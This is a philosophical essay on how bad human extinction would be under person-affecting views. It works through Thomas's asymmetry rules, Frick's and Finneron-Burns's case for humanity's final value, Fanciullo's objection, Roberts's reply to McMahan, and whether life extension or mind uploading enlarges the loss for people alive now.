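To compare two options, let X be the one with at least as many people and Y the other. The strength of the reason to choose X over Y is

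(N_X − N_Y) + (M_X − M_Y) + min(0, E).

N is the total welfare of the necessary people, who exist in both options. M covers contingent people, but it includes only as many from X as there are in Y, each counted at the average welfare of X's contingent people. E is the welfare of the remaining contingent people in X, counted at the same average. The last term counts E only when E is negative. We ought to choose X if the result is positive and Y if it is negative. If it is zero, either is permissible.

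The rule gives zero for Holtug's last inhabitants. Their own welfare is the same either way, and their descendants would have good lives on average, so they may repopulate the Earth or not. But if having children would make the last inhabitants even slightly less happy overall, then under the rule they ought to let humanity die out, no matter how many billions of people would have had wonderful lives. Anyone who rejected Holtug's conclusion because it seemed to justify extinction too easily may not find this rule much better.

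The rule has further implications for a catastrophe that kills people. A small version of Parfit's three outcomes has two present people. In peace, both live at 10, as do three future people. In a partial catastrophe, one present person dies early and ends up at 2, the other lives at 10, and three future people, different from those in peace, live at 5. In extinction, both present people end up at 2 and no future people exist.

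| Choice | Difference for present people | Difference for future people | Strength of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace over partial catastrophe | 20 − 12 = 8 | 30 − 15 = 15 | 23 |
| Peace over extinction | 20 − 4 = 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Partial catastrophe over extinction | 12 − 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 |

We ought to choose peace over either disaster, and the partial catastrophe over extinction, which is the natural order. But compared with peace, the partial catastrophe involves a loss of 23 and extinction a loss of only 16, even though extinction is worse than the partial catastrophe by 8.

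This is because future people count differently in different comparisons. Peace and the partial catastrophe both have three future people, so the wide part of the rule counts having lives at 5 instead of 10 as a total loss of 15. When we compare either outcome with extinction, those three people have no counterparts, so their happiness doesn't count and only the harm to present people does.

The three choices fit a consistent order, so transitivity holds, but the losses do not add up. If the outcomes had places on a single scale, extinction would be 31 units worse than peace, which is the sum of the 23 from peace to partial catastrophe and the 8 from there to extinction. On this rule it is only 16 units worse. We therefore cannot infer from the losses of 23 and 16 that extinction is the lesser disaster. It would also be a mistake to ask how bad extinction is on this rule without saying what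 we are comparing it with.

The mistake could affect real decisions. Suppose a coin toss will bring the partial catastrophe on heads and extinction on tails. We can prevent only one of these disasters, and there will be peace if the coin lands on the side that would have brought it. Thomas extends the rule to such cases by using expected numbers of people and expected total welfare, averaged over the possible results. Compared with doing nothing, preventing the partial catastrophe scores 11.5 (half of 23) and preventing extinction scores 8 (half of 16). So it seems we should prevent the partial catastrophe.

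Comparing the two plans directly gives the opposite answer. Present people have an expected total welfare of 16 if we prevent extinction and 12 if we prevent the partial catastrophe, a difference of 4. Preventing extinction leads to more future people, an expected 3 rather than 1.5, but their average welfare is 7.5 rather than 10. If we match 1.5 future people from each plan, their total welfare is 3.75 higher if we prevent the partial catastrophe. The remaining future people have good lives, so they don't count. Preventing extinction is therefore better by 0.25, and it remains the right choice even when doing nothing is also an option.

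### Where the order itself breaks down

The rule does break transitivity elsewhere. It requires choosing (5, 5) over (3, none) and (3, 100) over (5, 5), but permits choosing either (3, 100) or (3, none). Thomas gives an example of a full cycle.

| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | never exists | never exists |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

We ought to choose option 2 over option 1, because Adam gains 5 and the others have good lives. We ought to choose option 3 over option 2, because the same people exist and their total welfare rises by 30. But on a hard view we ought to choose option 1 over option 3, because Adam gains 5 and we have no duty to create Eve and Cain. So whichever option we choose, we ought to have chosen another.

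Thomas borrows a solution from voting theory, where similar circles arise when majorities prefer candidate A to B, B to C, and C to A. In his method, known as *beatpath*, a chain of choices is only as strong as its weakest link. An option is impermissible if some chain from it to an alternative is stronger than every chain back. Here the step from 2 to 3 has a strength of 30, while the chain back from 3 to 2, through 1, has a strength of only 5. Option 2 is therefore impermissible, and we may choose either 1 or 3.

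This gives usable advice, but it means that whether we may choose an option can depend on what else is available. If only options 1 and 2 are available, we ought to choose 2. Adding option 3 makes 2 impermissible and 1 permissible. Someone who thought the point of the Asymmetry was to keep things simple by leaving out people who might never exist may wonder whether this is worth the added complexity. Thomas replies that many non-consequentialist moral theories are also intransitive, so he doesn't see this as a strong objection.

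### Preventing misery or preventing extinction

At the end of the paper, Thomas uses his rules to compare three policies. If we keep the status quo, humanity will probably have a great future, but there are small and equal chances of extinction and of a "drab" future. A drab future contains as many people as a great one, but their lives are on average barely worth living, and some are bad. For the same sacrifice by present people, we could replace either the possible extinction or the possible drab future with a great one.

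All four of his rules reject the status quo. The two hard rules tell us to prevent the drab future. The two soft rules permit us to prevent either, but none of the four requires us to prevent extinction. Even a tiny fraction of bad lives in a drab future could outnumber everyone alive today, and preventing those lives is something the Asymmetry can require. (A different version of the narrow, hard rule, which Thomas tentatively rejects, lets the good lives in the drab future offset the bad ones and tells us to keep to the status quo.)

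His example counts the burden of prevention on present people but not the harm extinction would do to them, as if extinction would come only after they had died. If extinction would kill them, preventing it could be a large net benefit to people who count under every one of his rules. In the coin example, preventing extinction is the better choice because of the harm to present people. If there were only one present person instead of two, and that person ended up at 10 in peace and at 2 in either disaster, their expected total would be the same under both plans, and the rule would favour preventing the partial catastrophe by 3.75.

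## Reasons to preserve humanity that do not count possible people's happiness

Thomas's rules concern only how well people's lives go, and none of them requires us to prevent an extinction that leaves living people no worse off. Someone can accept the Asymmetry and still think that extinction would destroy something else of great value, just as someone can regret the death of a language without thinking that anyone is worse off for not speaking it.

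Frick argues that we have moral reasons to ensure humanity's long-term survival, and that these reasons come from the value of humanity itself, not from the happy lives that survival would add.

### The argument from additional lives

Frick calls the usual case for survival, that it would add happy lives, the Argument from Additional Lives. (The argument assumes that all else is equal, because a longer human history might also greatly increase the suffering of animals.)

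He denies that additional happy lives make the world better. On his view, wellbeing has only conditional value. If someone exists, it matters that her life goes well, but the happiness she would have is no reason to create her. Similarly, we ought to keep the promises we make, but we have no reason to make promises just to keep them.

The condition is that somebody exists, whoever that is. Frick compares two outcomes for three possible people, (5, 3, none) and (5, none, 5), where the numbers are levels of well-being and "none" means that the person never exists. He thinks (5, none, 5) is better because the people who exist in it fare better than those who exist in the other. This lets him object to Parfit's energy policy even though the policy makes no particular person worse off.

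The forum post *Against conditional beneficence* disputes the idea of conditional value. It argues that Frick confuses reasons that concern a person for her own sake with reasons that apply only if she exists. If a reason can be of the first kind without being of the second, we might have a reason to create someone for her own sake even before she exists.

To undermine the argument from additional lives, Frick needs only the claim that adding happy people is often neutral, over a wide range of wellbeing. This claim allows for exceptions. Frick mentions that someone might think the existence of van Gogh or Kafka made the world better because of their art, whether or not their lives went well for them. Refuting neutrality would not be enough to establish the argument. Broome rejects neutrality but, as Frick points out, doesn't endorse the argument, because he doesn't know how good a life must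 be before adding it improves the world. Broome is only inclined to think that the absence of future people would be bad.

Another objection is that the argument from additional lives gives us no reason to prefer a long history to a short one with the same number of equally good lives. For example, the 10^16 people in the benchmark future could be spread over 100 million years, or they could all live in a single generation, after which humanity dies out. As Finneron-Burns explains in *‘Humanity’*, Frick wants a reason to prolong humanity that isn't also a reason to increase the number of people alive at any one time.

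### Cherishing humanity without enlarging it

He bases this reason on humanity's final value, which he compares to that of natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. He thinks humanity is special partly because of our capacities for complex language and rational thought, our sensitivity to moral reasons, our ability to make and appreciate art and science, and our sense of history.

Frick thinks that cherishing, protecting and respecting a valuable thing need not involve wanting more instances of it. Someone who loves the Great Sphinx of Giza, to use Finneron-Burns's example, wants it to survive but doesn't want a second one beside it. Responding properly to humanity's value therefore requires being disposed to ensure that humanity survives, but not to fill the planet with people.

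Valuing something doesn't always involve wanting it to last. Christine Korsgaard pointed out to Frick that one can fully appreciate a concert without wanting it to go on. Frick replies that we savour events like concerts, whereas we cherish things that can survive for a long time if we take care of them. A critic might say that humanity is more like the concert, since it will end one day whatever we do. But a good ending is part of what makes a concert good, and it isn't obvious that the same is true of a species.

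Finneron-Burns raises the more serious difficulty that humans, unlike the Sphinx, die. If "humanity" means only the people who exist, we could cherish all of them, create nobody else, and let humanity die out with them. Frick told her he doesn't intend this conclusion. She suggests that humanity is more like a forest. Someone who wants a forest to survive needn't want more forests, but must plant new trees as the old ones die.

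The forest example seems to support Frick's view that we have a reason to create some new people. This reason is compatible with the Asymmetry because it comes from the value of what they would continue, not from how happy they would be. The number of people still matters up to a point, because a handful of survivors couldn't sustain physics or orchestral music. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, suggest that one human living for two billion years might contribute less to humanity's final value than six billion people living together over the next 5,000 years.

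### What this implies for Parfit's comparison

Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Only the last ends humanity's existence. Humanity's final value (its value for its own sake) can therefore make the difference between the two wars greater than the difference between peace and the first war, but only if that value is large enough.

Suppose we could measure the final value of humanity in life-years. With 40 years left per person, the first step takes 316.8 billion life-years from living people. The second takes another 3.2 billion, along with the final value of humanity. The second step is greater only if that value is more than 313.6 billion life-years, or about 98 percent of what everyone alive would lose by dying tomorrow. To make the second step ten times as great as the first, it would have to be about 3.2 trillion life-years. Frick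 explicitly takes no stand on how strong our reasons to preserve humanity are, so his view allows Parfit's verdict but doesn't imply it.

The calculation also assumes that the 99 percent war leaves humanity's value intact. If the war wiped out so many languages, traditions and institutions that a quarter of this value was permanently lost, humanity would have to be worth more than 627 billion life-years for the second step to be greater. If half were lost, the second step could never be greater, because both steps would destroy the same amount of humanity's value and the first would kill far more people.

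On the total view, the ratio between the two steps depended on whether 40 billion or 10^16 people would come later. On Frick's view this makes little difference, provided there are enough people for humanity to flourish. The length of the future might still matter, though he doesn't say how much. Someone can want a cathedral to stand for another 2,000 years without thinking that losing it now is twice as bad as if it had only 1,000 left. (All this also assumes that greedy neutrality doesn't cancel humanity's final value, as Mogensen fears it would.)

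### Debts to the past and unfinished work

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) that letting humanity die out would wrong our forebears who gave up life, limb or livelihood for the good of posterity. In their example, Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. He seems to have wronged Michael by wasting the gift, and we would similarly waste our forebears' sacrifices if we let humanity end. Future people's happiness matters in this argument because it makes those sacrifices more worthwhile. Since the people wronged really existed, someone who thinks an act can be wrong only if it wrongs somebody can accept this argument, unlike the view Beard and Kaczmarek defend elsewhere that possible people have a claim to be brought into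 existence.

Finneron-Burns objects in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it takes to realise the full benefits of a sacrifice. She also denies that failing to realise them betrays anyone's trust. If someone gives their neighbours a million dollars, hoping the neighbours will save for their children's education, and the neighbours remodel the kitchen instead, they have broken no agreement. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, with no sharp cut-off, and that trust doesn't require an agreement. They think the neighbours betray the giver's trust but might be justified.

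This seems right about Jeff, but the argument is weaker when applied to humanity. Most people who made sacrifices for posterity probably had their children or their country in mind, and much of what they hoped for has already happened. Kaczmarek and Beard also accept that people who benefit from a sacrifice aren't obliged to make a greater one in return.

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that it would be a shame if the human story stopped while some of its long-term endeavours were incomplete. Knutzen distinguishes *perpetuation-value*, the value of keeping something good going, from *progress-value*, the value of bringing a worthwhile project closer to its goal. Art has no obvious goal, so the only question is whether to continue it. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and extinction would leave that work unfinished.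 Knutzen thinks that learning how common intelligent life is in the universe would be meaningful even if it made nobody better off.

Unlike happiness, this value has a limit. If people completed all their worthwhile projects, Knutzen's reason to avoid extinction would disappear. He accepts this because he offers that reason as one among several. His account also covers less than Parfit's second ground, which included the arts and progress towards a just world. Knutzen argues that justice gives us a reason to treat people fairly if humanity continues, but no reason to make it continue. He has some sympathy for the worry that finishing science would be pointless if nobody benefited, and compares such progress to a pattern of lights that people form across the Earth but nobody ever sees from space. He replies that science differs from the lights because people organize it around something they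 have good reason to value, and can find meaning in taking part.

### Fanciullo's sequence

In *Why Prevent Human Extinction?*, Fanciullo criticizes Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard, among others. He thinks the additional values they propose will eventually conflict with the welfare of future people, and that their theories have no principled way to resolve the conflict.

Fanciullo sets early deaths aside by supposing that humanity would die out peacefully around 2200. Extinction is clearly better than an endless future in which everyone is miserable, and no sensible defender of final value would disagree. Presumably extinction is also better than a future in which every life is barely not worth living, and worse than one in which every life is barely worth living. Fanciullo then moves from one of these last two futures to the other by changing one life at a time.

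The table simplifies his sequence to 1,000 future people, whose welfare is either 1 or −1. In the last column, humanity's survival is worth an additional 100.

| Lives at 1 | Lives at −1 | Total welfare | Compared with extinction, on welfare alone | Compared with extinction, if survival adds 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | Better | Better |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | Equal | Better |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | Worse | Better |
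| 450 | 550 | −100 | Worse | Equal |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | Worse | Worse |

Fanciullo asks what a defender of final value should say about the third row, where total welfare is barely negative. If this future isn't better than extinction, humanity's final value seems to matter no more than the difference between one person's life being barely worth living and barely not, which is far less than its defenders had in mind. If this future is better than extinction, the point where futures stop being better must come further down the table. That point is 550 bad lives if survival adds 100, and 600 if it adds 200. Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose either number.

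One could respond that a range of these futures are incommensurate with extinction (*imprecisely equal* to it, in Fanciullo's terms), as Einstein and Bach may be in genius. Fanciullo replies that this range must also end somewhere before every life is bad, and that its end point seems just as arbitrary.

He doesn't claim to have refuted final value. He concedes that there may be a fact about where the switch comes, even if we can't discover it. But he thinks we should be suspicious of a value whose weight we can't determine when a simpler theory, on which only welfare counts, gives a clear answer in every case.

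Frick could reply that this uncertainty is normal whenever values conflict. Someone who thinks a rainforest is valuable for its own sake can't say exactly how many broken legs we should accept to save it, but few people conclude that only the broken legs matter. Fanciullo's preferred theory also gives clear answers only if we know which lives are worth living and by how much.

More importantly, Fanciullo's simpler theory counts the happiness of possible people in favour of survival, and Frick rejects that. If Frick is right, happiness doesn't make the future in the first row better than extinction. Humanity's final value has to make it better, so that value could be large even if it disappeared as soon as total welfare became negative. Frick would still have to explain why total welfare should determine when the value disappears, since he doesn't think happiness gives us a reason to create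 anyone. He might do better to say that humanity has to flourish to have final value, though that is no more precise.

So Fanciullo's argument has most force against people who already accept the total view and want to add something to it. Someone who is neutral about creating happy people can't fall back on the total view alone. If she stops believing that humanity has final value, she may have no further loss to count.

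### Outweighed or cancelled by misery

Frick accepts that future misery can defeat our reason to preserve humanity. Fanciullo reports him as saying that this reason would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled" if our more immediate descendants would have lives not worth living. If misery outweighs humanity's value, extinction still destroys something precious, even though it is better overall, but if misery cancels that value, there is nothing to regret.

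If the value of preserving humanity doesn't grow with the number of people but misery does, a large enough future will contain enough misery to outweigh that value. Suppose the value is 313.6 billion life-years, just enough to make the two steps in Parfit's comparison equally bad. Extinction tomorrow would then mean losing this value as well as living people's remaining years. To outweigh both losses, each of Holtug's 100 billion miserable lives would have to be as bad as losing a little over six years of life, rather than a little over three.

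Frick doesn't have to add things up this way. As Mogensen argued, someone who accepts the Asymmetry can deny that a future becomes worse whenever it contains some bad lives and many neutral additions. But anyone who thinks the badness of misery adds up across lives can't rely on a fixed final value to make survival better no matter how many people there will be.

### Species, persons or reason

It is also unclear what has this value. If the biological species *Homo sapiens* has it, the value would survive what Finneron-Burns calls the Stupid Virus, which takes away everyone's ability to reason. People would still exist, but without complex language, art or science. Most of what Frick admires would be gone, so he can hardly say that the species matters whatever its members are like.

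If the value belongs to individual people, we can respect it by treating each of them well, and nothing seems to follow about whether more people should exist after them.

If the value instead belongs to reason and what reason makes possible, other beings could carry it on. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines uploaded minds like those Mogensen describes, or conscious artificial intelligence, that keep doing science and enjoying their lives after the last human has died. On this account, we would have lost nothing of final value. She cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who goes further, arguing that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial minds with better lives.

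Frick gives another reason to think that the abilities of individuals aren't enough. He imagines that each generation dies and vanishes without a trace before the next is born. Every generation might reason brilliantly and write excellent music, but it would know nothing of its ancestors and have no traditions or relationships between parents and children. He thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. This suggests that he values a continuing human history, which needs people who have both the right abilities and connections to those who came before.

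Finneron-Burns reaches a similar view. She proposes that humanity consists of human bodies, reason, culture and flourishing, and ends if any of these disappears. To explain why the bodies matter, she appeals to Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. We may care that *humans* carry on science, just as we feel kinship with our own kind. But then the reason to preserve humanity seems to depend on our attachments, as it does for Scheffler, and not on a value that any impartial observer would have to recognize.

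### Roberts's reply to McMahan

In a 2024 paper, McMahan called extinction the worst of all practically possible outcomes, and he thinks that a good explanation of why has to refer to the people who would never exist. He discusses a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover in which, as in Da Silva's Highest High, a pill makes everyone alive as well off as possible but infertile. In Roberts's version, existing people have a wellbeing of 10 if they all take the pill. If many don't, existing people are at 8, but a great number of future people also live at 10. McMahan believes it would be worse if everyone took the pill. Since this would be better for everyone alive, he infers that it must be worse because of the people who could have had good lives.

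Roberts accepts much of McMahan's explanation, including that possible people matter even in futures where they never exist. But her loss distinction thesis contradicts another claim he needs, that missing out on existence counts against a future about as much as a similar loss to someone who exists in it.

McMahan argues that possible people's happiness counts, using a case much like Holtug's, about settling a distant planet. A great many settlers would have good lives, but a smaller number would almost certainly have bad ones. If only the bad lives count, it seems that we must leave the planet empty, which McMahan finds unacceptable.

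Roberts agrees that we may settle the planet but, like Thomas, appeals to the risk for each person. Each possible settler is much more likely to have a good life than a bad one. She compares settling the planet to treating a child whose life would otherwise be neither good nor bad. The treatment would very probably improve the child's life greatly, but carries a small risk of making it terrible. The parent may take that risk, even if the treatment turns out badly. Roberts concludes that we may likewise take the risk on behalf of each settler, without supposing that one person's happiness makes up for another's misery.

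However, Roberts still ranks the settled planet below the empty one, because some of the people on it are miserable. We are therefore permitted to choose an outcome that we can be practically certain will be worse. This is strange, though less strange than being forbidden to settle the planet.

She concludes that it may well be permissible to settle the planet and to work to prevent extinction, other things being equal. McMahan wanted to show that both are required and that extinction is the worst outcome, and she thinks we still lack a complete explanation of that. She hasn't ruled out that a theory based on persons could provide one, since she defends the loss distinction thesis only as credible.

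McMahan ended with a dilemma, which Roberts quotes. If our reason to create a happy person is weak, our reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people believe. If it is strong, we have a duty to have children much more often than most people would accept. But weak reasons might add up. Even if each unlived life counted for only a millionth as much as the death of an existing person, 10^16 of them would count as much as 10 billion deaths. Roberts would resist adding reasons up this way. She doubts that we could make up for letting one two-year-old's life become worthless by creating twenty happy children, or any number of them.

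McMahan's inference from the pill also leaves out Frick's explanation, that taking the pill might be worse because it ends humanity, not because of what the unborn would miss. To separate the two explanations, suppose that 100,000 people refuse the pill and their descendants keep the population at that size for 100 million years. About 125 billion people would still be born, but that is only one in 80,000 of the benchmark 10^16. On McMahan's explanation, this should be almost as bad as everyone taking the pill, whereas on Frick's, most of the loss disappears, provided that 100,000 people are enough to keep humanity's languages, arts and sciences alive.

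## How much the prospect of longer lives adds to the loss

Someone who gives no weight to humanity's final value or to the happiness of people not yet born can still think extinction would destroy far more than 320 billion life-years. That total is based on people alive now having about 40 years left on average. If researchers learned to stop ageing in time to help them, these people might have centuries left, and extinction would deprive them of that time.

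The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this possibility in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper mostly about the total view. He first imagined a person-affecting utilitarian who expects nobody now alive to live unusually long. On that assumption, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive, a loss Bostrom put in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. She should think preventing extinction very important, but she might do more good by working on something else.

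Bostrom then argued that she shouldn't be sure about the 40 years. Because forecasts about technology have been so unreliable, he thought it overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs coming in our lifetimes below 1 percent. People who lived to see them might also share in the resources of other stars. He admitted that extra resources might do little for them, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less. But advanced technology might turn resources into greater mental powers and "perhaps billions of subjective years" of life. Shulman notes in *person affecting views may be dominated* that a mind running on a fast computer could fit several years of experience into one calendar year.

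The poor record of forecasting is a weak basis for the 1 percent minimum. It is a reason not to be confident either way, but we can't use it to work out what the minimum should be, and many of the failed forecasts predicted breakthroughs that never came.

### The size of the gap

Suppose each person alive now has a 10 percent chance of living another 1,400 years (a figure from Bostrom's later work on AI) and will otherwise live another 40. The expected loss from extinction tomorrow is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years per person. The table compares this and some other prospects with the benchmark of 8 × 10^17 life-years.

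| Years left to each person now alive | Expected loss per person | Expected loss for 8 billion people | Benchmark divided by this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for certain | 40 | 320 billion | 2.5 million |
| 10 percent chance of 1,400, otherwise 40 | 176 | 1.4 trillion | about 570,000 |
| 1,400 for certain | 1,400 | 11.2 trillion | about 70,000 |
| 1 percent chance of a billion, otherwise 40 | about 10 million | about 8 × 10^16 | 10 |
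| 100 million for certain | 100 million | 8 × 10^17 | 1 |

Even if everyone alive today were certain to live 1,400 years, the loss from extinction would be about 70,000 times smaller than the benchmark. The benchmark equals 100 million years of life for a population of today's size, so present people could lose that much only if each had an expected lifespan of 100 million years, such as from a 10 percent chance of living a billion.

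The comparison also makes the person-affecting loss look too large relative to the total view's, because it counts only 80 years for each future person. If we could live for 1,400 years, they presumably could too. With 10^16 of them, the total view's loss would rise to 1.4 × 10^19 life-years, or 1.25 million times what present people would lose. That increase would be smaller if longer lives meant fewer births.

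If the risk of extinction is 20 percent a century, though, the gap between the total view and a person-affecting view nearly disappears, because most of humanity's expected future could belong to people already alive. Few of them would reach 1,400 even if they never aged. But if a treatment for aging reached them all, they would have about three-quarters of the life-years that humanity could expect.

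### Stopping ageing

In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen ask when the far future, which they take to begin in 100 years, could matter more to a living person than the near future. *Prudential longtermism* is true of someone if our acts affect her expected welfare mainly through their effects on the far future. They count a technology as supporting the *weak* version if it gives her more expected life-years after the 100-year mark than before it. It supports the *strong* version if it gives her at least 10,000 times as many after as before, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary.

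Someone who never aged could still drown or catch a fatal infection. Americans aged 30 had a 0.13 percent chance of dying in 2019, and if that risk never rose, a person would live another 770 years on average. They would have a 27 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years, but only about one chance in 450,000 of surviving 10,000. These figures leave out wars and global catastrophes. Gustafsson and Kosonen cite Toby Ord's estimate that the risk of human extinction in the next century is one in six. If that risk stayed the same every century, the average would fall from 770 years to about 320.

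They then calculate how likely anti-ageing treatment would have to be to work for the weak version to be true of a 30-year-old American. Without treatment, she can expect another 50 years. If it works for her, she can expect to live through 94 of the next 100 years and another 676 after that. An 8 percent chance of success gives her an expected 54 years after the next century and just under 54 during it, so any higher chance makes the weak version true of her. The strong version is much harder to satisfy. Even guaranteed treatment would give her only about seven times as many years after the next century as during it, and the strong version would require an annual risk of death of at most one in a million.

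Gustafsson and Kosonen don't claim that treatment is likely to work. They mention recent progress, but also a less optimistic researcher who thinks people might have to start treatment very young. A treatment that helped only people under 20 would reach a quarter of the simple population used earlier. Cryonics, which stores a brain at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of reviving it, might carry some older people through to a better treatment. But a revived brain could be destroyed in an accident, so cryonics doesn't establish the strong version either.

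### Uploads and copies

They think uploading someone's mind to a computer could. Whether it would benefit her depends on whether the simulation would be conscious and whether it would preserve what matters in survival, meaning whatever makes it rational to care about a future person as one cares about oneself. Many philosophers think this is psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories and similar links.

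A simulation might run for millions of years, but length alone isn't enough. Suppose each year of the simulated life keeps a share *w* of the previous year's psychology, and the strength of the link to the original person is the product of those shares. A year of welfare *u* that comes *n* years from now is then worth *uwⁿ* to her today, and an endless life is worth only

*uw* / (1 − *w*).

If she keeps 99 percent each year, living forever is worth as much to her as 99 years with no fading. For the strong version to hold, she would have to keep 99.9999 percent. Gustafsson and Kosonen doubt that simulated people would keep that much, since they would have little reason to fill their computer memory with the distant past. Steadily rising welfare might make up for the fading, but Gustafsson and Kosonen rely mainly on a computer's ability to run many copies.

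Suppose someone can have either one simulated copy that lives for four good years or two that live for three good years each. If we add up the copies' welfare, two copies are better for her, by six years to four. If we instead treat having two copies as a coin toss between them, one copy is better, by four years to three. Gustafsson and Kosonen defend adding by considering a third option, in which one copy lives for four years and another for one. This seems no worse for her than having the four-year copy alone, because that copy is still there and as closely linked to her as before. Taking one year from the first copy to give the second two more seems an improvement, and it leaves two copies with three years each. So two three-year copies seem better for her than one four-year copy.

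If this is right, enough copies can outweigh any amount of fading. If 99 percent is kept each year, about a million copies of every living person, each lasting forever, would match the benchmark.

But the argument has the same form as a well-known argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept the single-person version of that conclusion, which is that for any number of wonderful simulated lives you might have, some larger number of lives barely worth living would be better for you. Anyone who adopted a person-affecting view to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion will find it strange to accept this version in order to count extinction as a bigger loss. Thornley makes a similar complaint about fission.

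### Whether the distant years would be hers

The deprivation account, the widely accepted account of why death is bad, counts those distant years in full. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* describes how the philosopher Ingemar Patrick Linden uses this reasoning to argue that medicine should let people live for as long as they like. If only the amount of good life lost matters, losing 1,400 years is 35 times as bad as losing 40.

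McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, rejects that simple measure because it implies that the worst time to die is immediately after one begins to exist. Death would then be a greater misfortune for a fetus than for a young adult. McMahan thinks the strength of a present interest in a future good depends on how great the good will be and how closely one is connected to oneself at that later time. A fetus has hardly any psychological connection to the adult it might become, so it loses little by dying. Since these connections normally weaken over time, a woman of 30 has a weaker interest in a good year at 700 than in an equally good one at 31.

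McMahan does not say how fast the connections weaken, but the multiplication that Gustafsson and Kosonen use for simulations shows how much the rate matters. In the table, each future year counts in proportion to how strongly the person in that year is connected to the person now.

| Psychology kept each year | Value of 40 more years | Value of 1,400 more years | Expected loss with a 10 percent chance of 1,400 |
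|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 40 | 1,400 | 176 |
| 99.9 percent | 39 | 753 | 111 |
| 99 percent | 33 | 99 | 39 |

In the top row, the chance of a very long life makes extinction more than four times as bad for her. In the bottom row, it makes extinction only about a fifth worse. We don't know which row is closest to the truth, and connections might not fade at a constant rate. For example, someone could forget most of her first century but keep the same sense of humour.

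People who give no weight to unlived lives have some reason to discount the distant parts of very long ones, though this may seem unfair to the woman of 700, who would care about her own life as much as anyone does. In discussing prenatal harm, McMahan contrasts an injury before birth, which can frustrate strong interests that a person will have later, with an early death, which prevents those interests from ever arising. Extinction tomorrow would likewise prevent the 700-year-old's interests from arising, which puts her in much the same position as a merely possible person.

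McMahan also thinks that psychological connections require the same functioning brain matter. If a perfect replica were about to replace him, he would have no reason to look forward to its future as his own. So on his view, longer biological lives could add to the loss from extinction, but the lives of copies made from a brain scan could not.

*Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives* goes further and argues that a much longer life would be undesirable, partly because it would severely weaken these connections. But weaker connections explain only why later years are worth less to someone now, and in the table every extra good year still adds something.

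How connected people *feel* to such distant selves is a poor guide to how much they would really lose. The studies in *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span* found that this feeling was related to how likely people thought life extension was, so it might change with news about life extension.

### A full cup

A more familiar doubt is that seventy or eighty years is enough for anyone. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a "full cup" view on which dying before about seventy is bad, but living much longer doesn't make a person significantly better off. This view is about how much an extra year is worth to the person who lives it. He distinguishes it from the idea in medical ethics that everyone deserves a fair innings, which is about who should get priority when treatment is scarce. A fair innings would presumably be longer if people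 normally lived to 500.

If years after 70 counted for nothing, the possibility of life extension would add nothing to the loss. In the simple population where everyone would otherwise live to 80, the loss from extinction tomorrow would be 245 billion life-years instead of 320 billion. But this would also mean that the billion people already over 70 lost nothing by being killed, which is very hard to believe. On a milder version of the view, their remaining years have a little value, but their deaths are still only minor losses.

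Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the things that now come with it, such as illness, loneliness and bleak prospects. If people could be healthy and vigorous at 90, with friends who also expected to live for centuries, he sees no reason why their years should stop being valuable. Even in current conditions, many old people value their lives highly. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated this reluctance, and surviving patients were willing to give up even less time when researchers asked them again a year later.

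The study is good evidence against counting only the years up to seventy. It is much weaker evidence about someone's seven-hundredth year, when even a healthy person might be bored. Gustafsson and Kosonen mention the philosopher Larry Temkin, who has listened to his favourite rock music so often that it no longer gives him much pleasure. They suggest he try some new music. Forgetting the old music might also let him enjoy it again, but forgetting that much would weaken his connection to his earlier life.

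Another view is that each extra year of life adds value, but less than the year before. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, although it wouldn't change their life expectancy. His model of when to launch superintelligent AI uses a typical health economics estimate of how quickly the value of extra life declines. Applied to plain years, this estimate makes a 1,400-year life worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year one, rather than 35 times. With a 10 percent chance of the longer life, the expected loss is equivalent to about 92 ordinary years. This is still more than twice the original 40, but even further from the benchmark.

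### Relying on small chances

A 10 percent chance of 1,400 years of life involves the kind of probability people consider before an operation, but the prospects that come near the benchmark combine smaller chances with much longer lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of living for 40 billion years adds as much to someone's life expectancy as a certain extra 40 years, yet hardly anyone would give up the certain 40 years for it.

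Gustafsson and Kosonen accept that their argument may look like fanaticism. They reply that people who don't maximize expected value are open to *money pumps*, series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave the person certainly worse off. This is a real drawback, though some may prefer it to basing their decisions on the remotest possibilities. Either way, a person-affecting view doesn't avoid the problem. Anyone who rejects the total view because it lets a one-in-a-million chance of 10^16 extra lives outweigh everyone now living should be just as suspicious of an argument that relies on a tiny chance that the living will survive for billions of years.

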